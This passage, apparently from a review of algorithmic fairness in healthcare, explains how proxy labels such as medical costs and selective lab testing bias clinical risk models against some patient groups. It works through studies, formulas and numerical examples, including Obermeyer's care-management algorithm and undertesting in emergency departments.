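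Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research for possible reasons for the lower spending on Black patients. Even insured patients may lack transport, or be unable to leave a job or children to see a doctor. Black patients trust the health system less on average, and studies have found that physicians perceive them differently, for example in how much pain they can tolerate. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure how much each of these factors contributes, but they found that Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

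### Changing the label

The manufacturer had reasons for choosing costs. The programmes exist partly to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. However, care management works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it raises spending on primary care and help at home. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore tried two other labels that seemed closer to the programme's purpose. One was avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the other was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

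They trained a model on each, and a third on total cost for comparison. All three models used the same method and left out race. They trained on two thirds of the data and tested on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
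|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others. The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first row and the last, though a developer comparing the models on overall accuracy might have thought the choice of label unimportant.

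Even 26.7% is well below the 46.5% in the simulation. A model has to predict next year's conditions, whereas the simulation used the conditions that clinicians later recorded. The simulation also only replaced White patients with Black patients and did not re-rank everyone. The 46.5% is therefore better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what a retrained model would select.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. Random selection within each band of scores, at the hospital's actual enrolment rate for that band, would have given 18.3%. Selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9%. Many administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so the comparison doesn't measure the doctors' judgement alone.

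The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the features and the training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable", but they reported only the change in scores and gave no data on later enrolment or patients' health.

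### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, generalise from this case. An organisation wants B, such as help for the sickest patients, but has an algorithm predict A, such as next year's spending. If the error in A as a measure of B differs by race, the algorithm can reproduce that bias on a larger scale. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider this mechanism distinct from other sources of algorithmic bias and harder to detect. For example, a model trained on data from too few Black patients may predict their costs poorly, and an audit against recorded costs can reveal this. The same audit can miss a wrong training target, because the model may still predict costs accurately in every group.

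The argument applies beyond medicine. Obermeyer and colleagues mention hiring algorithms trained on supervisors' ratings and policing algorithms trained on recorded crime, which depends partly on where the police look.

Label bias can occur even when the label is recorded without error. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a hospital algorithm that predicted length of stay. The plan was to send case managers to patients with short predicted stays, because helping them leave early would free beds fastest. But a short stay is a poor measure of who needs a case manager. The algorithm learned that patients from poorer postcodes tended to stay longer, so these patients would have received less help. The developers abandoned the algorithm before deployment.

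### Are chronic conditions a better measure?

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy label, because it comes largely from diagnosis codes, which miss undiagnosed illness. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* describes the same problem with reported diagnoses of diabetes.

This objection weakens the remedy more than the original finding. If doctors miss more disease in Black patients, the true difference in illness at equal scores is larger than 4.8 conditions against 3.8. The blood pressure and laboratory results also support the finding without relying on a diagnosis, although they exist only for patients who were tested. But a model retrained on diagnosis counts would still underestimate the needs of people with undiagnosed disease.

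The direction of the error is also uncertain. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits a year than White patients (4.31 against 4.94), and so fewer routine chances of a diagnosis. But they had nearly twice as many emergency visits and spent more days in hospital, where staff also record diagnoses.

The sickest patients may not be the ones whom the programme helps most. Someone with eight advanced illnesses may gain little from a nurse who coordinates appointments, while someone with poorly controlled diabetes may avoid a hospital stay. The benefit to a patient is the difference between what would happen with the programme and without it, and no record contains both outcomes. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems deal with this by assuming that people with the greatest needs benefit most, so that ranking patients by need also ranks them by benefit. If benefit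 instead peaks at a moderate level of illness, a programme that selects patients by need will choose some of the wrong people, even if it measures need perfectly.

The objection does not justify the cost label, because a hospital that selects the most expensive patients also has to assume that they benefit most. But it does mean that the 46.5% figure does not measure how much the bias harmed Black patients' health. To measure that, researchers would need evidence of the programme's effect at different levels of illness, ideally from a randomised trial. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) developed a method that simultaneously corrects for errors in the outcome, treatment effects and selection bias. The techniques it builds on require the error rates to be known, and hospitals usually don't know them.

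### When leaving out a feature improves the prediction

A developer who has only the cost label can still choose the features. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that including every available feature can be a mistake when the label is a proxy. The usual advice is to include them all, because a useless feature should do no harm.

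As before, Y is the true outcome and Ỹ the label, here the proxy. X now stands for the features that a model already has, and Z for one or more that the developer could add. The theorem compares two models that both predict the proxy as well as their features allow:

Ŷ(X,Z) = E[Ỹ | X, Z]  and  Ŷ(X) = E[Ỹ | X]

It gives the difference between their mean squared errors when the target is the *true* outcome:

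E[(Ŷ(X,Z) − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ(X) − Y)²] = G − 2 E[Cov(Ŷ(X,Z), Y | X)]

where G = E[Var(Ỹ | X)] − E[Var(Ỹ | X, Z)]

If the result is positive, the larger model is worse at predicting the true outcome. G is the amount by which adding Z reduces the error in predicting the proxy, and it is never negative. The covariance is positive if, among patients with the same X, the larger model tends to give higher predictions to those who really are sicker. Adding Z therefore improves the prediction of the true outcome only if twice this covariance is greater than G.

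G counts against the larger model, even though it is an improvement on the proxy, because Z spreads out the predictions for patients who would otherwise have received the same one. This spread adds error unless it follows real differences in illness closely enough.

For example, suppose a group of patients have identical diagnoses, but half had high medical spending last year and half had low spending. True need and the proxy are measured on the same 100-point scale. Next year, the high spenders average 56 on the proxy and 52 on true need, while the low spenders average 46 on the proxy and 50 on true need. A model without past spending predicts 51 for everyone, which is 1 point from the average need of each half. A model with past spending predicts 56 for the high spenders and 46 for the low spenders, each 4 points from their average need. Adding past spending reduces the mean squared error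 by 25 on the proxy but increases it by 15 on true need.

High spenders in this example are slightly sicker, but adding past spending to the model does harm because the model exaggerates the difference. Adding it would have helped if the true needs had been 54 and 48. For a single feature in a linear model, the formula implies that the feature helps only if its relation to the true outcome has the same direction as its relation to the proxy and is more than half as strong.

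The paper's own rule for leaving out a feature covers a clearer case. It applies to a single feature Z when the larger model's prediction is linear in Z. The developer should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, it has no correlation with the true outcome on average, or if

sign E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] = −sign E[Cov(Ỹ, Z | X)]

The condition is met when Z rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. Leaving Z out is then guaranteed to reduce the error, but it can also help when the condition isn't met. In the example, past spending doesn't meet the condition, but including it still makes the prediction of need worse.

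A variable can be positively associated with a proxy but negatively associated with the outcome that the proxy represents. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there, and so is less likely to offend in future, but is still more likely to be arrested again. In the paper's simulation, every variable has a variance of 1 and the links between policing, behaviour and arrests have a strength of 0.4. When neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the formulas in the supplement show that, among people with equal past arrests, neighbourhood has a covariance of 0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future offending.

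Suppose two patients have the same number of recorded diagnoses, but one sees a doctor every month and the other every two years. The frequent visitor may well be healthier, since doctors have had many more chances to find something, but will probably receive more diagnoses and higher bills next year. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were statistically significant predictors. These are not relevant to stroke, but they identify people who use a lot of health care.

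Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding features cannot increase the expected error if the proxy equals the true outcome plus random noise that is independent of all the features.

### Testing the rule on the care-management data

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tried leaving out features in the data that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained two models to predict future cost, one with 150 predictors covering age, sex, race, current health and past spending, and one with only the 128 that described current health. To protect patients, the released data contain synthetic records that approximate the statistical relationships in the originals.

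They then enrolled the patients with the highest scores and counted how many had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. They repeated this for programmes of different sizes, up to about 20,000 places. At every size, they enrolled more of these high-need patients and more Black patients with the smaller model, even though its label was still cost. The paper presents the gains as curves and gives no single number for them.

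The result shows that a developer can reduce the harm from a bad label without having a better one for training, though it probably overstates the benefit somewhat. The smaller model relied on recorded health to predict cost, and the researchers judged it by recorded health a year later. A patient with undiagnosed diabetes may look healthy in both years, so errors that persist in the records make a model built on them look better than it is. The experiment also removed 22 predictors at once, so it does not show whether past spending, age, sex or race caused the most harm. Whether race belongs in a model at all depends partly on whether the label is accurate.

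The researchers could make this comparison only because the dataset contained a measure of health as well as costs. Usually the true outcome, Y, is missing. A developer can calculate how Z relates to the proxy, but has to assume how Z relates to Y among people with the same X. The paper suggests collecting the true outcome for a small sample, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to compare sets of features.

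If even that is impossible, the developer can simulate the true outcome under a range of assumptions. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did this with 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They generated hypothetical future crimes from age and the number of past arrests, and varied the effect of having been arrested in a heavily policed area from strongly negative to strongly positive. A model that excluded the area had a higher AUC on these simulated crimes than one that included it when the effect was negative, and a lower AUC when the effect was sufficiently positive. Developers can use such simulations to find which assumptions would justify including the feature, though not to learn the real effect. A criminologist, or in medicine a clinician, can then judge whether those assumptions are plausible.

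### Since 2019

Guidance for developers and hospitals now routinely covers the choice of label. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a check on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) set out four steps in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* for organisations to find and reduce bias in algorithms already in use. They drew on work with dozens of health care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators, and reported that biased algorithms were in use throughout the health system. Researchers have also re-examined cost labels with newer tools, such as the bias-detection method AEquity.

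There is less agreement on how often a better label is available. The 2019 study was an unusually favourable case because the hospital already held diagnoses and laboratory results alongside the bills. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) agree that more accurate labels would be ideal but say they are often expensive or infeasible to obtain. They also point out that the 2024 theorem offers no method for choosing which features to remove.

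They propose having experts list the criteria that matter for the true outcome, and using only those as features. They tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as correct. They then created a biased label by raising men's scores and lowering women's, by up to 2.5 points on average.

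One set of models used text embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document. The researchers left out gender as a separate feature, but a model could predict it from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%, so models trained on the biased scores could learn to favour men. Another set used a language model's ratings of each application on hundreds of specific items, such as past coursework, grades and work experience. These models selected classes with smaller gender disparities and higher true scores.

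The experiment did not involve patients. A medical version might ask clinicians to list signs of serious illness but leave out spending and the number of visits, which mainly show how much care people use. The smaller model in the care-management data also excluded such features. But an item such as "poorly controlled diabetes" can count towards a patient's score only if somebody has tested the patient's blood.

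## Untested patients recorded as healthy

A laboratory test avoids the main fault of the cost label because it measures the disease rather than the money spent on it. But only some patients get the test, and many developers record everyone else as free of the disease. The label can therefore understate illness in a whole group even if it is correct for every tested patient.

### Why developers count untested patients as negative

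*Clostridioides difficile* is a bacterium that causes diarrhoea and often spreads in hospitals. *Clostridioides difficile infection surveillance in intensive care units and oncology wards* (Ötleş, Balczewski and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a model that estimates each inpatient's risk of the infection every day. The outcome was a positive clinical test more than three days after admission, and clinicians ordered the test only when a patient had new diarrhoea and they suspected the infection. Of 2,044 admissions, 39 had this outcome. The other 2,005 counted as negative, including any infected patient whom nobody tested. The model flagged 235 admissions, and 226 of these counted as false alarms. Most probably were false, but any alarm about an infected patient who wasn't tested would also have been counted this way.

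One reason developers label untested patients "negative" is that doctors usually skip a test because they see no sign of the disease, so the label is correct for most of these patients. Another is that a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to the rest. Chang and colleagues cite further examples of this practice, including a model of infection with MRSA, a bacterium resistant to common antibiotics.

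Sepsis is more complicated because no single test defines it. The current consensus definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Researchers infer suspicion from doctors' orders because software cannot observe it directly. In *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score*, Kotter, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2025) required an order for a blood culture and intravenous antibiotics on at least four of seven days. If the culture came first, the antibiotics had to follow within 72 hours; if the antibiotics came first, the culture had to follow within 24. The patient also needed a discharge code for organ dysfunction. Only 301 of 51,712 admissions met all the criteria. The team then labelled each hour of a hospital stay by whether sepsis would begin within the next few hours. If a doctor never ordered a culture, the team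 labelled every hour of that patient's stay negative.

This label does not depend on the result of the culture. *Trends in Empiric Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Use for Suspected Community-Onset Sepsis* likewise identifies suspected sepsis by a blood culture, a lactate measurement and an intravenous antibiotic, whatever the two tests showed. It does not use discharge codes for sepsis because hospitals apply them inconsistently. Some definitions also count missing tests as normal when scoring organ failure. In *The influence of gender on the epidemiology of and outcome from sepsis*, a missing component of the organ failure score adds nothing to the total, so an organ that nobody checked counts as healthy.

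Researchers can count the cases missed by recording untested patients as healthy only if they test patients whom doctors did not. Viprey, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *A point-prevalence study on community and inpatient Clostridioides difficile infections (CDI)*, collected 3,163 leftover diarrhoea samples from 12 European countries. A central laboratory tested them all for *C. difficile*, whether or not the local doctor had requested it. It found 84 cases among hospital samples, 13 of them with no local test, and 19 among community samples, 11 of them with no local test. After excluding children, two patients who had another sample tested within two days, and two without clinical data, the team counted 3 hospital cases and 9 community cases as truly missed.

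None of the nine community patients received treatment, and eight had no *C. difficile* test in the following six months. A developer working from their records would have labelled those eight as healthy throughout. The true number of missed cases is probably higher, because the study could include only people who had a stool sample sent to a laboratory.

### What a model learns from these labels

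A positive record requires that the patient has the disease and that a doctor orders the test. Suppose that the test is always right and that testing depends only on the features X and the group A. Among patients with the same X and A, being tested is then unrelated to being ill, so the two probabilities multiply:

P(Ỹ = 1 | X, A) = P(Y = 1 | X, A) × P(T = 1 | X, A)

The model learns a risk equal to the true risk times the probability of being tested. If doctors test 80% of a group of 100 patients with a true risk of 30%, they find 24 of the 30 cases, and the model learns a risk of 24%. If they test half of an equally sick group of the same size, they find 15 cases, and the model learns a risk of 15%.

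The testing probability causes the same problem here as the recording rate did in the earlier examples, but a developer can estimate it because the records usually show who was tested. DCEM, a later algorithm for learning from such labels, uses this information.

The formula fails if doctors respond to something that is not in the data. Suppose again that 100 patients have an average risk of 30% and doctors test half of them, but this time they choose the 50 who look worse. If the risk is 45% among those 50 and 15% among the others, the records will contain an average of 22.5 cases instead of 15. Doctors who choose well therefore miss fewer cases than the testing rate suggests. Dividing the recorded risk by the testing probability would give 45%, well above the true average of 30%.

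### Disparate censorship and undertesting

Chang and colleagues introduced two terms for differences in testing. Disparate censorship means that the overall share of patients tested differs between groups:

P(T = 1 | A = 0) ≠ P(T = 1 | A = 1)

The word "censorship" comes from statistics, where a censored value is one the observer cannot see. An untested patient's true outcome is censored in this sense.

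Undertesting compares patients at the same level of risk. If r is a patient's risk given the features, group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 when

∫ max(0, P(T = 1 | r, A = 0) − P(T = 1 | r, A = 1)) dr > 0

This integral adds up how much less likely doctors are to test group 1 than group 0 at each level of risk, counting the difference as zero where they test group 1 more. It is positive if doctors test group 1 less over some range of risk, even if they test it more elsewhere. Both groups can therefore be undertested relative to each other, for instance if doctors test women less at high risk and men less at low risk.

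Three hypothetical groups show that disparate censorship and undertesting can occur separately.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of low-risk patients tested | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of high-risk patients tested | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Share of the group at high risk | 50% | 25% | 80% |
| Share of all patients tested | 50% | 35% | 50% |

Doctors are equally likely to test patients in groups 1 and 2 at each level of risk, but they test a smaller share of group 2 overall because it is healthier, which is disparate censorship without undertesting. Groups 1 and 3 have the same overall testing rate, but doctors are less likely to test a patient in group 3 at either level of risk. A researcher who compared only the overall rates would notice the harmless difference in group 2 but miss the harmful undertesting of group 3.

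Undertesting doesn't always hide disease. If doctors test men once their risk reaches 2% and women once it reaches 4%, but nobody with a risk below 5% is ill, they still find every case. A lower overall testing rate also doesn't always go with a larger share of missed cases. In the *C. difficile* study, Romanian hospitals had requested the test for 46% of their samples and British hospitals for 87%, yet six of the 25 Romanian cases (24%) had no local test, compared with three of the ten British cases (30%). These numbers are too small to show which country missed the larger share.

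### When ranking suffers and when it does not

Chang and colleagues then asked when such labels make a model rank patients less well in one group than in another. They describe the process with a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. The features X influence both the disease Y and the testing decision T, and the group A also influences T. The recorded label Ỹ depends on Y and T. The graph may also include arrows from A to X and from A to Y, and the results depend on which are present.

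The paper measures the gap between the two groups' AUCs and the gap between their cross-group AUCs (xAUCs). A group's xAUC is the chance that a random sick patient from that group has a higher score than a random healthy patient from the other. Ideally, this chance is the same whichever group the sick patient comes from. The second measure is necessary because halving every score in one group leaves the AUC within that group unchanged but ranks its sick patients below more of the other group's healthy patients.

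If neither optional arrow is present, the groups have the same features, and the same features carry the same risk. The features then contain no information about group membership, so the model treats both groups alike and ranks them equally well, even if doctors test one group much less often. It still underestimates everyone's risk. This holds only if the developer leaves group membership out of the model. In the example above, a model that included it would learn a risk of 24% for one group and 15% for the other. Chang and colleagues consider identical groups unlikely in practice, because features such as blood pressure or past use of care often differ by race or sex.

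In the second setting, group membership (A) influences patients' features (X), but patients with the same features have the same risk in either group. For example, high blood pressure might be more common in one group. Chang and colleagues assume that a single score determines who is ill, and that doctors test everyone whose score exceeds a threshold, which can differ between groups, plus a few people below it at random. The paper proves that both gaps shrink to zero with enough data if the higher-risk group's threshold is no higher than the lower-risk group's, so undertesting the lower-risk group creates no gap.

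For example, suppose that everyone with a score of at least 5 is ill, and that the higher-risk group makes up 50% of patients with a score of 5.2 and 80% of those with a score of 6.8. Doctors test the higher-risk group from a score of 5 and the lower-risk group only from 7. Ignoring the few random tests, the records then show disease in 50% of patients at 5.2 and 80% at 6.8. Both figures are too low, because all these patients are ill, but they are in the right order. If the thresholds are swapped, the records show disease in 50% of patients at 5.2 and only 20% at 6.8, so the recorded risk falls as the true risk rises. A model trained on these labels can easily mistake the sicker patients for healthier ones.

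In the third setting, A influences Y, so the same features carry different risks in different groups. Chang and colleagues give the example of heart attacks, which may cause different symptoms in women and men. They prove that the gaps again disappear if the model includes the patient's group as an input and doctors deciding whom to test weigh the features in the same proportions as those features contribute to disease risk in that group. Doctors can require a higher risk before testing women than men, provided that the women at highest risk are still the most likely to be tested.

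That condition fails if doctors judge women by symptoms typical of men. Suppose that women with chest pain have a 20% risk and doctors test 90% of them, while women with nausea and breathlessness have a 30% risk and doctors test 50%. The recorded risks are then 18% and 15%, so the model ranks the women with chest pain higher even though their true risk is lower. Adding sex as a predictor does not correct this, because the recorded risks are in the wrong order among women.

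### The simulation

These proofs give conditions under which a gap vanishes, but they do not show that one must appear when the conditions fail. Chang and colleagues therefore simulated two equal-sized groups of patients, with ten features per patient. A patient was ill if a score computed from the features was at least 5. The testing threshold was 5 in one group, so doctors missed no ill patients there, and rose in steps from 5 to 7 in the other. For each pair of thresholds, the researchers trained one model on the recorded labels and another on the true labels, then compared both models' predictions with the true labels.

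When the higher-risk group had the higher threshold, the gaps in both AUC and xAUC grew as the threshold rose. When the lower-risk group had the higher threshold, the AUC gap never exceeded 0.01 and the xAUC gap stayed between 0.04 and 0.06, close to the results with true labels. These results held even when doctors missed nearly all the cases below the threshold in the lower-risk group, where few people were ill. In the third setting, the researchers progressively changed how the disease depended on the features in one group. Both gaps widened as this change grew, and widened further as doctors tested that group less.

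The small gap from undertesting the lower-risk group is a difference in how well the model ranked patients. The study did not measure whether the missed patients were harmed or whether the predicted risks were correct. The simulation also made the strict assumptions that a perfect model could separate the sick from the healthy without error, which is rarely possible in medicine, and that doctors applied a fixed threshold to almost everyone. Chang and colleagues write that it is unclear how far their assumptions hold in practice.

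### Testing in two emergency departments

The same paper compared how often Black and White patients were tested during real admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. Black patients were less likely to get several common tests, including blood counts and blood cultures, but the comparison did not adjust for how ill the patients were.

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) made that adjustment in a larger study, *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, which covered 336,824 emergency visits at the Boston hospital and 541,310 at the University of Michigan. At both, White patients had a median age about nine years higher than Black patients, had more urgent triage scores on average and were more likely to be admitted. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients' visits included a complete blood count, compared with 60.5% of Black patients' visits.

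The researchers then paired each Black patient's visit with a visit to the same hospital by a White patient of the same age and sex, with the same triage score and main complaint. This produced 94,320 matched visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan.

| Test | White patients, Boston | Black patients, Boston | Difference, Boston | Difference, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | +1.7 points | +2.0 points |
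| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | +1.5 points | +1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | +0.9 points | +0.7 points |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

(The researchers calculated the differences before rounding. A positive difference means more tests for White patients.)

Matching removed about four fifths of the Boston gap in blood count testing. White patients got more tests for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, before matching, but Black patients got more afterwards. If these differences in testing leave disease undetected, a model trained on the Boston records could underestimate infections in Black patients and heart damage in White patients.

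The matched gaps in testing are a better guide than the raw gaps to what affects a model, because a model also compares patients with similar features. But if a developer left out the main complaint or the triage score, the gap in testing between patients who look alike in the data would be larger.

Matching also relies on the triage score, which a nurse assigns. Chang and colleagues cite research suggesting that nurses may score Black and White patients differently for the same problem. If nurses rate Black patients as less urgent than they are, the matching pairs them with White patients who are less ill. The Black patients should then get more tests than their matches, so they would be undertested even if testing rates were equal. The results were similar when the team repeated the matching without the triage score. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because dropping the score removes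 both the possible bias and an adjustment for real differences in severity, and the two effects could partly cancel out.

The matched visits also do not represent all patients. In Boston, they include 51% of Black patients' visits but only 19% of White patients' visits. In Michigan, the figures are 69% for Black patients and 16% for White patients. Visits with an unusual complaint were less likely to be matched. The researchers did not match on other illnesses or medical history, which might explain more of the difference but might themselves contain bias.

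Hospital admission raises the same difficulty. Even after matching, 37.7% of White patients and 35.0% of Black patients in Boston were admitted after the visit. Some testing differences narrowed when the researchers analyzed admitted patients separately from those sent home. But if doctors admit Black patients less readily than equally sick White patients, this separation hides part of the problem.

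### Lactate tests in intensive care

Doctors measure lactate, which rises in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, to judge how severe sepsis is. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) studied 15,601 adults with sepsis in MIMIC-IV's intensive care records and adjusted for illness severity, other diseases and the circumstances of admission.

The odds of a lactate test on the first day were 19% higher for Black patients than for White patients (95% confidence interval 6% to 34%). There was no clear difference for Asian or Hispanic patients, for women, or for people with limited English. In later testing, women had 6% fewer measurements than men, and race made no clear difference. Patients who had come in for planned care had 70% more measurements than others, a far larger difference than any between demographic groups.

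These results do not necessarily contradict the lower rate of blood cultures among Black patients at the same hospital, because the two studies are about different decisions. Every patient in the lactate study met the Sepsis-3 criteria, which in this kind of data normally require a culture and antibiotics, so somebody had already suspected an infection. The study therefore cannot include septic patients whose infection no doctor suspected.

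This selection could also explain some of the extra testing. If doctors order cultures for Black patients only when they look very ill, the Black patients who enter such a study will be sicker on average, and sicker patients get more lactate tests. The median lactate on the first day was 2.5 millimoles per litre in non-White patients and 2.2 in White patients, which fits this explanation. But the median organ failure score was the same in both groups, and lactate can be higher for many other reasons.

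### How much a small gap can matter

For a model, the ratio between the groups' testing probabilities matters more than the difference in percentage points. In Boston, the blood culture rate was 0.9 percentage points lower for Black patients than for White patients, or about 8% lower in relative terms. If that ratio applied to equally sick patients at every level of risk, and the model could infer race, a White patient with a 20% risk of infection and a Black patient with a 21.7% risk would get the same score. Such a difference would change few clinical decisions. The gap amounts to about 420 cultures across 47,160 visits by Black patients in the matched Boston data, or less than one a week over nine years, and many of those cultures would have been negative.

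Chang and colleagues reply that even small differences could have widespread effects, because doctors use these tests in many different diagnoses. An average over all visits can also hide a larger gap among patients for whom the decision is difficult. Suppose 5% of patients always get a culture, 80% never do, and doctors are unsure about the other 15%. The Boston averages would then mean that, in the uncertain group, doctors order cultures for about 35% of White patients and 30% of Black patients. The model would learn a risk about 15% lower for Black patients in this group, where a prediction would be most useful.

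Testing can differ much more by medical history than by race. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues estimated how often doctors ordered a urine test for early kidney disease among 123,460 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research study. Diabetes raised the odds of a test in any six-month period about tenfold, and high blood pressure raised them nearly threefold. The odds were 49% higher for people who were not White and 11% higher for people in the most deprived fifth of areas. A standard prediction model therefore underestimated risk mainly in people without diabetes. The team estimated that if doctors had monitored all patients as closely as the best-monitored ones, there would have been 1.55 diagnoses for each one predicted among people without diabetes, and 1.13 among people with it.

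Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues conclude that protected attributes such as sex and ethnicity had a small influence on testing compared with clinical factors such as diabetes, but the difference between men and women is still large enough that it can distort a label considerably. Women's odds of being tested were 31% lower than men's. Because doctors rarely ordered the test, this means women were roughly 30% less likely to be tested, a relative gap nearly four times the one in blood cultures in Boston.

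Underdiagnosis common to all groups may do more harm than differences in underdiagnosis between groups. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used blood samples that UK Biobank had taken from all participants, whether or not a doctor wanted a test. Among people whose blood sugar was in the diabetic range, 99% of those with a test from their general practice in the previous year already had a record of diabetes, compared with 39% of those without one. Some of this difference arises because doctors keep testing people they have already diagnosed. The team also trained models to find people with undiagnosed diabetes, kidney disease or anaemia. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer of these people than models trained on the blood results.

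### Undertesting or overtesting

A lower testing rate in one group may mean that doctors test that group too little or the other group too much. The definition of undertesting cannot distinguish these cases, because it only compares groups and sets no standard for the right amount of testing. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their results could reflect either. If doctors order blood counts for White patients who do not need them, Black patients may be better off without the extra tests.

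Overtesting does not bias the labels if the tests are accurate. A healthy patient is recorded as negative with or without a test, so 1,000 unnecessary tests in healthy White patients would not change any labels. The labels become biased only when some untested patients are ill. To determine whether a difference in testing rates has biased the labels, researchers need to know how many of the extra tests found disease and how many untested patients had it.

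But tests are not always accurate. Bacteria from the skin can contaminate a blood culture, so if doctors overtest one group of patients, that group will have more false positives and appear to have more infections than it does. A model trained on these results will then overestimate that group's risk relative to the other group's.

Overtesting affects sepsis labels even when every test result is correct, because some definitions, such as that of Kotter and colleagues, count the order for a culture towards the diagnosis. If a patient's kidneys are failing for a reason other than sepsis, and a cautious doctor orders a culture and several days of antibiotics, the patient is recorded as having sepsis even if the culture is negative. If doctors are more cautious with White patients, the records will overstate sepsis among them, and equally sick groups of Black and White patients will have different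 rates of recorded sepsis even if doctors miss no cases among Black patients.

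## Models trained only on tested patients

Counting untested patients as healthy can mislabel some of them. An alternative is to leave them out, so that every label comes from an actual test. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) describes this approach as widely used in medicine. For example, researchers have trained some models only on people who took a COVID-19 test, and others only on people who had gold-standard imaging for a disease that thickens the heart muscle.

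A model trained only on tested patients can work well for patients whom doctors are going to test anyway, for instance to decide whom to test first. But developers usually want a model that helps doctors decide whom to test at all. That model has to be accurate for patients whom doctors would not have tested, and its training data contain none of them.

### When dropping the untested works

The risk that a tested-only model learns, P(Y = 1 | X, T = 1), equals the risk among all patients with the same features if, once the features are known, the decision to test has nothing to do with who is ill:

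P(Y = 1 | X, T = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X, T = 0)

In the earlier example of two equally sick groups, a model that counted untested patients as healthy learned risks of 24% and 15%. A model trained only on tested patients learns the true risk of 30% for both groups, from 24 cases in 80 tests and 15 cases in 50. Dropping the untested patients therefore removes the bias in this case, even though doctors tested one group much less.

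Doctors must also test some patients of every kind, so that P(T = 1 | X) is above zero for all X. If they never test people under 30 who have no chest pain, the data contain no outcomes for them, and the model has to extrapolate from older patients or those with chest pain. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections for selection often fail with selective labels even when the data include everything the experts knew. When doctors agree more consistently about whom not to test, the model has fewer exceptions to learn from.

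*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates of an algorithm's performance when both conditions hold. When the decision-maker has information that isn't in the data, the paper can give only a range, which can be wide. If doctors test 50 of 100 patients and find 22 cases, for example, the risk in the whole group could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the untested patients are ill, to 72%, if all of them are.

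### When doctors know more than the data

Doctors usually know more than the data shows, because they see things that nobody records, such as sweating or pain. In the earlier example of 100 patients who look alike in the data, doctors tested the half who looked worse. Those patients had a 45% risk, and the rest had a 15% risk. A model trained only on the tested patients would predict 45% for all 100, which is correct for the tested patients but three times the actual risk for the others.

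The two methods can also produce opposite biases between groups. Suppose 30% of patients in each of two groups have a disease. Doctors test everyone in group 1 but only the half of group 2 who look sicker, and 45% of that half have the disease. A model that includes group membership and counts untested patients as healthy would estimate an average risk of 30% for group 1 and 22.5% for group 2. A model trained only on tested patients would estimate 30% and 45%, making group 2 appear sicker than it is.

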